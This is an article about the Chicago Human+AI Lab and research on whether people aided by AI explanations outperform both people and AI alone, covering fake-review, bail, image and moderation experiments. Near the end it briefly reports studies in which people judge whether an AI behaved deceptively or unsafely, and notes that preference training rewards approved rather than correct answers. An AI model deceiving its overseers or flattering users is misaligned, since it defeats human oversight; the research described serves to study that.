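# The Chicago Human+AI Lab's research on making people and AI decide better together

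## The lab and its goal of people and AI outperforming either alone

The Chicago Human+AI Lab at the University of Chicago studies how people and artificial intelligence (AI) can work together. Chenhao Tan, an associate professor of computer science and data science, leads it. The lab is also called CHAI, an abbreviation it shares with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a different organisation. The Chicago lab's stated goal is to build "the best AI for humans". It now works mainly on language models and scientific discovery. In its early years, the goal meant more narrowly that a person with an AI adviser should judge hard cases, such as whether a hotel review is fake or a defendant will reoffend, better than the person or the AI would alone.

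### From persuasion to advice

Tan came to the subject by studying language. After degrees in computer science and economics at Tsinghua University, he did a doctorate at Cornell on how the wording of a message affects what people think and do. One study, from 2016, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change their minds. According to *New Asst. Prof. Chenhao Tan Explores The Future of Human-Centered AI*, a profile by his current department, UChicago CS, posters who wrote "we believe" changed their minds less often than those who wrote "I believe", and arguments persuaded more often when they followed the poster's style.

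Research on deception led from there to AI advice. People are poor at spotting lies in text, and Tan argued in a talk, *Towards Human-Centered AI* (UChicago CS, 2020), that algorithms can learn more from such data than how to copy human judgment. Liu, Lai and Tan distinguish "emulating" tasks from "discovering" tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021). In emulating tasks, people define the right answer, so human performance is 100% by definition and an AI has little to add. In discovering tasks, an outside event determines the answer, such as what a defendant does after release, and both people and AI can be wrong about it. The lab's early experiments mostly involve discovering tasks. Tan said in 2023 that his interest is "more about extending what people can do" (UChicago CS, *Assistant Professor Chenhao Tan Receives Sloan Research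 Fellowship*).

The lab's first experiments on assisted decisions predate its move to Chicago. Tan spent a year at the University of Washington and three at the University of Colorado Boulder before moving to Chicago in January 2021. At Colorado, Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested AI help in detecting fake reviews. Several of the lab's alumni were students at Colorado.

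In the 2021 profile, Tan's main question was what AI should do for people, as well as what it can do. Many systems keep a "human in the loop" to confirm a model's yes-or-no decisions or to supply it with training data. Tan instead wanted AI to make suggestions it can explain, for instance on bail or medical treatment, and people to weigh them using their own expertise and values. Part of his argument was that these decisions often fall to one person, or a handful with very little help, and that a method that helps one decision maker could help all of them.

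His page at UChicago CS divides the work into three strands. The first is understanding human decisions. The lab uses natural experiments to study how language sways people, and looks for signs of bias in people's explanations of their own decisions. The second is human-centered explanations, where the lab tries to fit what a model shows to how people will interpret it. The third is new forms of interaction, which include delegating tasks to AI, summarising documents around the decision a reader has to make, and letting people improve language models by explaining a few examples to them.

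### Two meanings of "better"

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave the field the term complementary performance. For accuracy, the condition is:

team accuracy > max(human accuracy, AI accuracy)

An assistance gain is a weaker result than complementary performance because it only requires the team to be more accurate than the human alone. The two are easy to confuse. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that reported benefits from AI explanations and found assistance gains in nearly all of them but complementary performance in hardly any. In a task of guessing people's income bracket, for example, participants were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with AI, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

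*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) makes the same distinction, using the terms "human augmentation" and "human-AI synergy". *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated successor to that meta-analysis, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. So fewer than a tenth of the results could have shown complementary performance, and those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

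Which test matters depends on whether the AI could be used alone. Bansal and colleagues reason that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds something, which favours the stricter test. But Liu and colleagues note that many researchers hold that a judge or doctor must make the final decision for legal and ethical reasons. Where that is so, the AI can't decide alone, and a large assistance gain is valuable even if the AI would score higher by itself.

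### Knowing when to follow

A team can beat its better member only if the person follows the AI's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. This is called appropriate reliance, while over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish all three from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust it blindly and do well because it happens to be accurate. Experiments still rarely measure appropriate reliance. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis kept 22 papers that measured it objectively.

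In an invented example, a person and an AI each judge the same 100 cases, with two possible answers per case. The person alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80, including 60 that both get right. That leaves 10 cases where only the person is right, 20 where only the AI is right, and 10 where both are wrong. They therefore disagree on 30 cases. Someone who always chose the correct answer when they disagreed would get 90 right, 10 more than the AI alone.

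Now suppose two imperfect people see the AI's advice. Both follow it in 16 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, but they differ in how often they stick to their own answer when they should.

| Cases | Number | Keeps own answer on 6 of 10 | Keeps own answer on 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 6 | 3 |
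| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Team total | 100 | 82 | 79 |

Both people score well above their unaided 70, but only the one who scores 82 beats the AI. Compared with simply copying the AI, a person gains a point for each AI error they correct and loses a point for each correct AI answer they reject. The person who scores 82 gains 6 − 4 = 2 points, while the other's net change is 3 − 4 = −1. A person who rejects four correct answers must correct at least five errors to beat the AI.

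Changing how often a person follows the AI cannot by itself produce complementary performance. If a person follows it in a fixed share *r* of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, the expected score is 60 + 20*r* + 10(1 − *r*), or 70 + 10*r*, which ranges from 70 to 80. To score higher, the person has to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The person who scored 79 followed it 80% of the time when it was right and 70% when it was wrong, too small a difference to exceed 80.

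Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyze the problem in general form, using a table of every combination of right and wrong for the person, the AI and the final decision. They prove that outperforming both depends on each being able to correct the other's errors. They also use seven clinical case studies to describe a "dominance trap", in which people lose the habit of correcting a strong AI. A better AI makes fewer errors, and people are less inclined to look for them.

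Explanations were supposed to help with this. An explanation is information shown with a prediction to indicate why the model made it, such as highlighted words or similar past cases. Bansal and colleagues describe the hope that people would grow sceptical when the reasons didn't make sense. Suppose a model calls a hotel review fake and highlights the words that counted most. The reader might go along if those words are a string of empty superlatives, but has some reason to keep their own answer if the model has highlighted the name of the street. In the 100 cases, good explanations would raise both the 16 and the 6. An undated page of the Chicago Human+AI Lab describes its aim as effective collaboration "through explanations". Tan has said, in a talk at UChicago CS, that explanations should ideally improve decisions by making models more transparent, though his own experiments found that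 current methods fall short.

Explanations can help people catch an AI's wrong predictions only if the reasons given for those predictions look wrong to the reader. Liu and colleagues point out that in discovering tasks, an AI may pick up patterns that are real but counterintuitive to people. A reason that makes no sense to the reader could then reflect either a mistake by the AI or a real pattern the reader doesn't know about.

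### What people want to hand over

None of this arithmetic touches on whether people want an AI involved in the first place. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, put that question to a survey while both were at Colorado. They proposed that four factors shape the wish to delegate:

- motivation: whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or values the result
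- difficulty: the effort, expertise, social skill and creativity the task takes, and confidence in human ability to do it
- risk: who answers for failure, how likely it is and how much harm it does
- trust: whether the AI is able, whether it shares the person's values, and whether the person needs to understand its reasons

They then collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and daily life. Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each rated one task on these factors. They also chose how to divide it on a four-point scale: 1 (the person alone), 2 (the person leads, the AI assists), 3 (the AI leads, the person assists) or 4 (the AI alone). About half answered as if doing the task themselves. The rest answered an "expert" version, which left out motivation and had them imagine asking someone else to do the task. Lubars and Tan kept 992 responses,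 roughly five per task in each version.

People mostly wanted help while staying in charge. The most common choice in both versions was 2, and none of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, the threshold for an overall preference for full automation. Among the examples Lubars and Tan give, scheduling a business meeting averaged 3.0, diagnosing flu 2.4, judging a defendant's risk of reoffending 1.8, and explaining a cancer diagnosis and its treatment to the patient 1.4.

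Trust best explained the differences. Belief in the machine's ability correlated with delegation at 0.52 in the personal version and 0.59 in the expert one, and belief that it would act in the person's interests correlated nearly as strongly. People preferred to keep tasks that need social skill or creativity. After Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests, motivation, risk and the need to understand the AI's reasons showed no significant correlation with delegation. The last result was slightly awkward for a group that was about to spend years on explanations, but explanations could still help people decide better even if wanting them doesn't predict delegation.

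The overall pattern deserves more weight than the score of any single task. Each score is a rough average of five answers, and respondents agreed with each other only a little better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement, was 0.06 for the personal version and 0.17 for the expert one. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most disputed tasks. Respondents also had to imagine the AI, with no facts about how well it or a human performs. These attitudes date from 2019, and Lubars and Tan expected them to shift. If people want to delegate more because they believe the machine is capable, which a correlation can't establish, they may be more willing to delegate today.

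### A piece of evidence, or a gold standard

The survey suggests that people care about more than the accuracy of the final answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make a related case from the theory of knowledge. They define complementarity as the team having a lower loss, or error, than either the person or the AI alone, and they argue that this test alone cannot be the gold standard for working with AI.

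They argue, in part, that there is no settled theory of when complementarity should arise. It can also be measured only after the true answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI on the current patient. Because the test is relative, a person and an AI that both judge badly can pass it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and a better average can hide worse errors for some group of people. The test also doesn't account for the size of the gain or what it took to achieve it.

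A team can also be reliable without complementarity. If the AI makes no errors on a task, no team can beat it, but a person who always defers to it will do very well. An AI that makes few errors also leaves little room for improvement. If it gets 98 of 100 cases right, working with a person can add at most two more correct answers.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as evidence that a decision process is reliable. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that someone is justified in accepting a computed result if the process behind it reliably gives adequate results for that task. They count the person, the AI and the rules for consulting it as one process. A record of complementary performance helps justify a patient's or regulator's belief that this process is reliable, alongside evidence that it predicts the right thing, that tests match the conditions of use,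 and that someone trains the users and monitors the errors. They give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voices with a well-tested tool. The examiner and the tool nearly always agree, and every extra round of checking takes time and has to be defended under cross-examination. That process can be highly reliable with almost no complementarity gain, and trying to increase the gain would mostly delay trials.

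To account for the cost of the interaction, they propose "efficient complementarity", which requires Δ − λ*c* to be positive. Δ is the team's gain, calculated by subtracting its loss from that of the better single performer, *c* is the cost of the interaction, and λ is an exchange rate. In the 100-case example, the person who scored 82 made two fewer errors than the AI. If consulting the AI added a minute per case, avoiding each error took 50 minutes. A cancer clinic might gladly accept that, but a website sorting hotel reviews would not.

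A drawback of this proposal is that two careful assessors could disagree about the same team, because each institution sets its own λ and the weight of the other evidence depends on context. Despite the criticism, complementary performance remains a fairly good target for experiments where the true answers are known and the question is whether a given interface helped people beat a given model. It is much weaker as grounds for certifying a system for use in a hospital or a court. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to require it. They recommend that regulators instead ask for monitoring, incident reports and fresh validation when the AI changes, and that designers publish a checklist covering how people consult the system, how large and stable any gain is, and what it takes to sustain it.

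## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

Between 2018 and 2021, Tan's group published three large studies of whether AI advice and explanations help people judge hard cases. In the first two, people did clearly better with AI assistance than without it. In the third, they did better on only one of three tasks. None of the studies found complementary performance, in which people working with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. The models were simple ones that weighed words or a defendant's record, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but complementary performance has been similarly hard to achieve in later studies with language models.

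### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and Mechanical Turk workers had written the other half about imagined stays. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. They showed those 320 reviews to workers, with 80 workers in each condition. Each worker judged whether 20 reviews were genuine and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

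The conditions ran from no help to strong steering. Some workers saw the review with the model's ten most heavily weighted words highlighted, or beside two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, but without the model's answer. These explanations alone raised accuracy only slightly. Other workers saw the answer too:

| What the worker saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Model's answer | 61.9% |
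| Model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Model's answer and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Model's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

This is a large assistance gain, and explanations account for much of it. But they seem to have worked mainly by making people defer to the model. Workers who saw the shaded words followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% of reviews would have scored 71.2%, barely less than the 72.5% these workers achieved.

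When Lai and Tan shaded words at random, workers still followed the model more often than did workers who saw only its answer. Telling workers that the model was only 50% accurate also made them follow it more than telling them nothing about its accuracy. That effect disappeared when the statement added that the model was right "5 out of 10 times". Workers followed correct answers more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that Lai and Tan checked, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

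People may have needed to learn the model's patterns before they could use them. For example, the classifier treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, probably because people who imagine a stay name the city instead of particular places. A reader who only sees the word highlighted is unlikely to work that out. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) therefore tested tutorials on the same reviews, in three experiments with 480 people each.

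In the first experiment, people studied written guidelines (for example, that fake reviews contain more superlatives), ten worked examples or both, and then judged on their own whether reviews were fake. After this training, they were right about 60% of the time. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples improved accuracy significantly over no training. Examples that an algorithm picked to cover the model's main patterns worked no better than random ones.

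Everyone in the second experiment took a tutorial, and most then had live help. Colouring words green for genuine and red for fake raised accuracy to around 70%, and adding the model's answer did not raise it significantly further. Lai and colleagues favour the coloured words because they leave people more control. This is only partly true, because a reader can get close to the model's answer by counting the red and green words.

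The third experiment compared explanations from the simple classifier with those from BERT, a more accurate neural network (90.9% against 86.3%). People learned more from the simple classifier's explanations and did better with them.

In their review of earlier studies, Bansal and colleagues list this study's accuracies as 54.6% for people alone, 74.0% for people with AI and 86.3% for the AI alone. Here too, AI assistance made people more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the AI alone. Lai and colleagues saw some hope in the 26 of 320 people (8%) shown coloured words who beat the model on their own 20 reviews. But luck could explain this result, because 20 reviews is a small sample. If the person and the model made errors independently, a person who averages a little over 70% would outscore an 86% model by luck about one time in ten.

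The evidence on reliance is mostly indirect. In a small preliminary study, all 12 participants who had seen worked examples were confused about why the model counted particular words as fake or genuine. They made up reasons to help them remember, and made-up reasons are a poor basis for deciding when the model is wrong.

### Cases unlike the training data

Both hotel studies gave the model a considerable advantage. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, so the test cases closely resemble the ones the model learned from. The model then makes few errors, and a person who performs near chance is unlikely to find them. In practice the cases change, and models do worse on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues expected people to handle the change better than models and so have more to contribute.

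They tested this on three tasks: whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five professions a short biography described. For the first two, the model learned only from defendants above their mid-twenties, which made younger ones unfamiliar. For the third, it learned from longer biographies, and the short ones were unfamiliar. Each task had 1,296 Mechanical Turk participants across six conditions, and everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Without any help, people compared with the AI as follows:

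| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI were significantly less accurate than the AI alone in every task. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases. It was no longer significant for defendants, but the AI alone was still more accurate on biographies. Live help improved people's accuracy only on the biographies, and no form of help significantly changed accuracy on the defendants.

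The narrower gap is weaker support for the idea than it sounds. In the pretrial task, it closed largely because the AI's accuracy fell to 55.0%, where guessing would get 50%, and people without help were already as accurate as the AI. More encouragingly, people in the pretrial task agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the cases were unfamiliar. The same happened in some conditions of the reoffending task but not with the biographies.

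Liu and colleagues also tested interactive explanations. Participants could change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. In both defendant tasks, people rated these explanations as more useful than fixed highlights. But the interactive explanations didn't make people more accurate or reduce over-reliance, and sessions took about 12 minutes instead of 7.

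The interactive version may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong features. In the reoffending task, people who had used it were more likely to name race and sex among the features that influenced them most. Race did correlate with the recorded outcome in that dataset, so this isn't clear proof of bias, but a court would not want an explanation to draw attention to race or sex.

These mixed results across tasks support a complaint that Tan's group made the same year. Its survey, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), covered the tasks, forms of AI assistance and measures in more than 100 papers. It found that the field lacked common frameworks for choosing among them, which made it hard for researchers to build on each other's work or reach general conclusions. The group's own experiments show the problem. Lai and Tan measured "trust" as the share of predictions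 people followed, which rises whether the advice they follow is good or bad. A result about hotel reviews, where people perform near chance without help, also may not apply to biographies, where they perform well above it.

### When people are as good as the AI

Bansal and colleagues instead kept the AI from being much more accurate than people by choosing test questions on which the two did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. They found complementary performance on every task.

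Explanations, however, did not significantly improve team accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which showed the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure, but it did not significantly improve accuracy either.

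Similar skill doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap between people and AI was roughly seven points on both their familiar defendant cases and the law school questions, yet the defendant cases produced no complementary performance. They suspect the type of task matters too. Most people can tell whether a beer review is favourable, but few have any experience of predicting whether a stranger will be rearrested.

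Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide much broader evidence that relative skill matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

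One set of experiments in the meta-analysis changed the task but kept the interface and the AI's 73% accuracy the same. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, Tan's group had chosen tasks on which complementary performance was unlikely. The group had reason to choose them, since people most need help with these decisions.

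The meta-analysis also found that the combination of people and AI performed 0.27 below the better partner when choosing among fixed options, but 0.19 above it when creating open-ended content, such as text or images. The difference between the two kinds of task is significant, but the 0.19 gain is based on only 34 results and isn't significantly different from zero. The evidence is therefore stronger that the combination does better at creating than at deciding, and weaker that it reliably outperforms either partner alone at creating.

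Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and neither did showing its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less effort into both and more into dividing the work between people and AI.

### Answers people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer. Their clearest example of a helpful explanation is a path drawn through a maze. Solving a maze is slow, but anyone can quickly check whether the AI's path hits a wall. The person can then accept the correct paths and solve only the mazes the AI got wrong. This can work even when the AI is less accurate than the person.

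Highlighted words in a hotel review don't allow such a check. They indicate what the model relied on, but people can't tell from them whether the writer stayed at the hotel. Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers. They class 21 of them, including those from all three studies by Tan's group, as having neither checkable explanations nor complementary performance. Another five had both. The remaining three showed complementary performance, but people did just as well on them without explanations.

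The fit is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the outcomes had been published. At least one of the five successes, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful. An earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, counted it as a failure because the AI was better than top players. The argument is still persuasive as a guide to where explanations might help. Its practical implication is rather bleak, because many of the decisions that interest Tan's group, such as bail, have no answer that anyone can check at the time.

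### Advice from language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which people might find easier to question than coloured words. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, provides some support for this, with larger assistance gains in experiments where the AI gave explanations. That reverses their 2024 result, but it comes from comparing different experiments, without correction for the number of comparisons. An assistance gain can also come from deferring to a strong AI, as happened with the hotel reviews.

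Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception, and recruited more than 420 people online. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On the test questions, a majority vote of people got 49.9% right and the AI got 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between their answers, based on how confident each was, got 69.3% right. The study was far too small to show that this 0.4-point gain was real.

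People had little room to improve on the AI's answers, since they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence also poorly predicted which questions those were, and on deception it did no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

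The other method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts the AI was unsure of. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception, because the AI divided up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

These were lay people working with one model, and experts might well do better. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, used stronger models and found more room for improvement, but also a clearer case of people losing their independence. The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of them about whether an AI had behaved deceptively or unsafely. They deliberately chose tasks that both people and models found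 hard. People alone got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet got 65.3%. Picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

Showing people three candidate answers with reasons left their overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.7%. Their accuracy rose on the items Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items it got wrong. As a result, the share of all items on which a person could correct Sonnet dropped from 12.7% to about 7%.

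Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the help. Still, the details suggest how people went wrong. The researchers hid the AI's ranking and shuffled its candidates so that people would not simply take the first. On one set of deception questions, when the AI's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

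## Fitting explanations and models to people and their decisions

In its early experiments, Tan's group found no case in which explanations helped people outperform the AI. In *Human-centered AI*, a talk at the University of Chicago, Tan (2024) attributed this to the "neglect of human interpretation". Explanation methods describe what a model did but leave people to interpret it. Tan compared a person to a puzzle piece whose shape a developer must know to build an AI that complements it. To find that shape, the group has asked people which images look alike, which words matter and where they would trust a model, and has built the answers into its systems.

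### What explanations leave out

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turned the diagnosis into a formal argument. They distinguish three things that a person working with an AI may need to understand:

- the true rule of the task, *f*, which gives the right answer for each case
- the model's rule, *g*, which gives the model's answer
- the model's errors, *z*, where *z*(*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise

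A judge deciding on bail mainly needs the first, while a defendant who wants to appeal a risk score may care more about the other two.

Most explanation methods use only *g*. The first theorem shows that such explanations can help a person guess the model's answer. The second theorem covers the usual situation, in which the person already sees that answer. An explanation derived only from *g* then can't improve the person's understanding of the right answer, or of whether the model is wrong, unless the person has some intuition about the task. The proof assumes that the model's answer is already the best it can give for the case. Once the case and the model are fixed, the explanation adds no information about the truth. Someone with no knowledge of the task can't check the explanation against anything, so they do best to follow the model every time and can't be more accurate than the model.

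Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic without knowing any human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of characters to sport, but can't tell whether that link is correct.

The theorem isn't very surprising, since a person assumed to have no relevant knowledge has nothing to add. Its more useful implication is that researchers have to specify which intuition they expect an explanation to work with. Chen and colleagues write that an explanation can activate something people already know, such as that a defendant's race shouldn't count, or teach them something new, as when a reader works out why "Chicago" might point to a fake hotel review. The second possibility is close to the lab's later work on generating hypotheses. They also suggest including information about errors in the explanation,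 such as how often the model is right when it relies on "Chicago".

They then tested the role of intuition on 242 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants saw a person's age and education, a prediction of whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a highlight on the attribute that supposedly mattered more. The predictions came from a made-up model, and half of them went against what most people would guess. For 106 participants, the attributes appeared only as "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the predictions 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the attributes' real names.

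A cleaner comparison comes from the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with predictions that fitted these beliefs 91% of the time when the explanation highlighted education and 84% when it highlighted age. Whether the prediction was plausible seems to have mattered far more, since the same people agreed with implausible predictions only 22% to 25% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so the experiment shows that explanations that match people's intuition are more convincing, but not that they lead to better decisions.

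### Past cases that look alike to people

An explanation can also be a similar past case. A doctor unsure about a chest X-ray might want to see the most similar earlier X-ray with pneumonia and the most similar one without. Software usually measures similarity by comparing the model's representations of the images, which are the lists of numbers the model converts them into before classifying them. But a model trained only to classify may give similar representations to two images that look quite different to a person. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained one model both to classify images and to match people's sense of similarity.

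They first asked crowdworkers which of two candidate images looked more like a reference image. They collected 4,000 judgments on a set of 200 photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 on a set of 3,166 chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia.

They then took a standard image-recognition network and trained it further to minimise this quantity:

loss = λ · Σ [−log *p*(*y* | *x*)] + (1 − λ) · Σ max(*d*(*r*, *a*) − *d*(*r*, *b*) + 1, 0)

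The first sum is the usual classification penalty, which is large when the model gives a low probability *p* to the true label *y* of an image *x*. The second sum is over the human judgments, where *r* is the reference image, *a* is the candidate people chose, *b* is the one they rejected, and *d* is the distance between two images in the model's representation. The penalty for a judgment is zero when *b* is at least one unit farther from *r* than *a* is. If *a* is at distance 4 and *b* is at distance 3.5, the penalty is 4 − 3.5 + 1 = 1.5, and training moves *a* closer to *r* and *b* farther away. The weight λ balances the two sums, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

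For a new image, the system shows the nearest training image from each class without showing the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues call this neutral support. They also tested a "persuasive" version, which pairs the nearest image from the predicted class with the farthest image from the other class, so that the predicted class looks right. They included this version to check how well the model had captured how people judge similarity, and they advise against using it in practice.

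| What people saw beside the new image | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random image from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral support, ordinary model | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral support, fitted model | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive support, ordinary model | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive support, fitted model | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary model alone | 97.5% | 97.3% |

On the butterflies and moths, people did worse with the ordinary model's choices than with random ones, even though the model was almost always right. That is good evidence for Tan's diagnosis. Fitting the model to people raised their accuracy by 35 points on this task and by 15 on the X-rays, where the participants had no medical training. But with neutral support they still did worse than the model alone, by 18 points on the X-rays.

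Why the fitted model helped so much is less clear. For each new image, Liu and colleagues also showed people the nearest image of the same class according to each model, and asked which looked more similar to the new one. People preferred the fitted model's choice only 53% of the time for the insects and 52% for the X-rays, and the X-ray result wasn't significantly different from chance. Better matches from the right class can hardly explain a gain of 35 points. The fitted model may have helped mostly by choosing images from the wrong class that people could tell apart from the new one.

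### Relevant words, trusted regions and useful sentences

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fitted highlighted words to what readers consider relevant. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from a model that was right 85% of the time. The standard explanation coloured the ten words that counted most towards the model's prediction, which could include words like "this" and "to". The researchers asked people to mark relevant words in ten reviews, trained a small second model to predict which other words they would find relevant, and greyed out the rest. The greyed words stayed visible because hiding them would have concealed part of what the model relied on.

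In the first experiment, with 118 people, each participant saw explanations based on their own choices. Participants found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they were not significantly more accurate. In the second, with 161 people, the explanations were based on the majority view of earlier participants. On randomly drawn reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong predictions that participants followed, fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. There was no improvement on the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment. Lai and colleagues attribute this to an unlucky sample, since two of those reviews accounted for much of the error.

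The explanations seem to have worked because people know which words express an opinion. When the model was wrong, greying out irrelevant words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 36% to 44%. This fits the theory of Chen and colleagues, but the test was designed so that the AI was wrong on half the reviews, far more often than usual. If people behaved the same way at the AI's normal error rate, the reported figures would imply about 91% accuracy with selective explanations and 88% with ordinary ones. Both are higher than the AI's 85%, but neither experiment measured how well people judge film reviews without help, which they may not need.

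Content moderators face too many comments to judge each one, even with an AI's help. Reddit's moderators write keyword rules, but those rules also catch friendly jokes that contain swear words. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people decide in advance where to trust a model. A moderator searches for a keyword, looks at how the model classifies comments that contain it, and adds the keyword as a rule if the model seems reliable there. The system then reports a comment only if it contains a chosen keyword and the model predicts that it is toxic.

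The target was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic, along with reasonable coverage. Precision mattered because when the researchers tried a version of the model on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down for reporting too many harmless comments. In an experiment with 240 crowdworkers, people's rules combined with the model outperformed both the model alone and keyword rules alone on Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the model was trained on. On Reddit comments, which it was not trained on, the combination outperformed the model but not the keyword rules. The Wikipedia result is complementary performance in a narrow sense, because toxic comments that the rules don't cover go unreported and don't count against the combination.

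*Decision-Focused Summarization* (2021) applies the same thinking to long documents. Its method selects the sentences that bear on a particular decision, rather than covering what the text is about as an ordinary summary does. It learns from past texts paired with their outcomes. The test task, modelled on investors reading analysts' reports, was to pick sentences from a restaurant's first ten Yelp reviews that would help a reader predict its average rating after 50 reviews.

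### Whether fitting copies people's mistakes

Chatbot developers also train models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Tan's 2024 talk was to close with a comparison between this method and his own. The data can look similar, since Liu and colleagues also asked people to choose between two options. The main difference is that preference training aims for answers people approve of, whereas the lab's methods aim to help a person reach an answer that is correct by some outside standard. People can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, as happened with the fitted explanations in the first film-review experiment.

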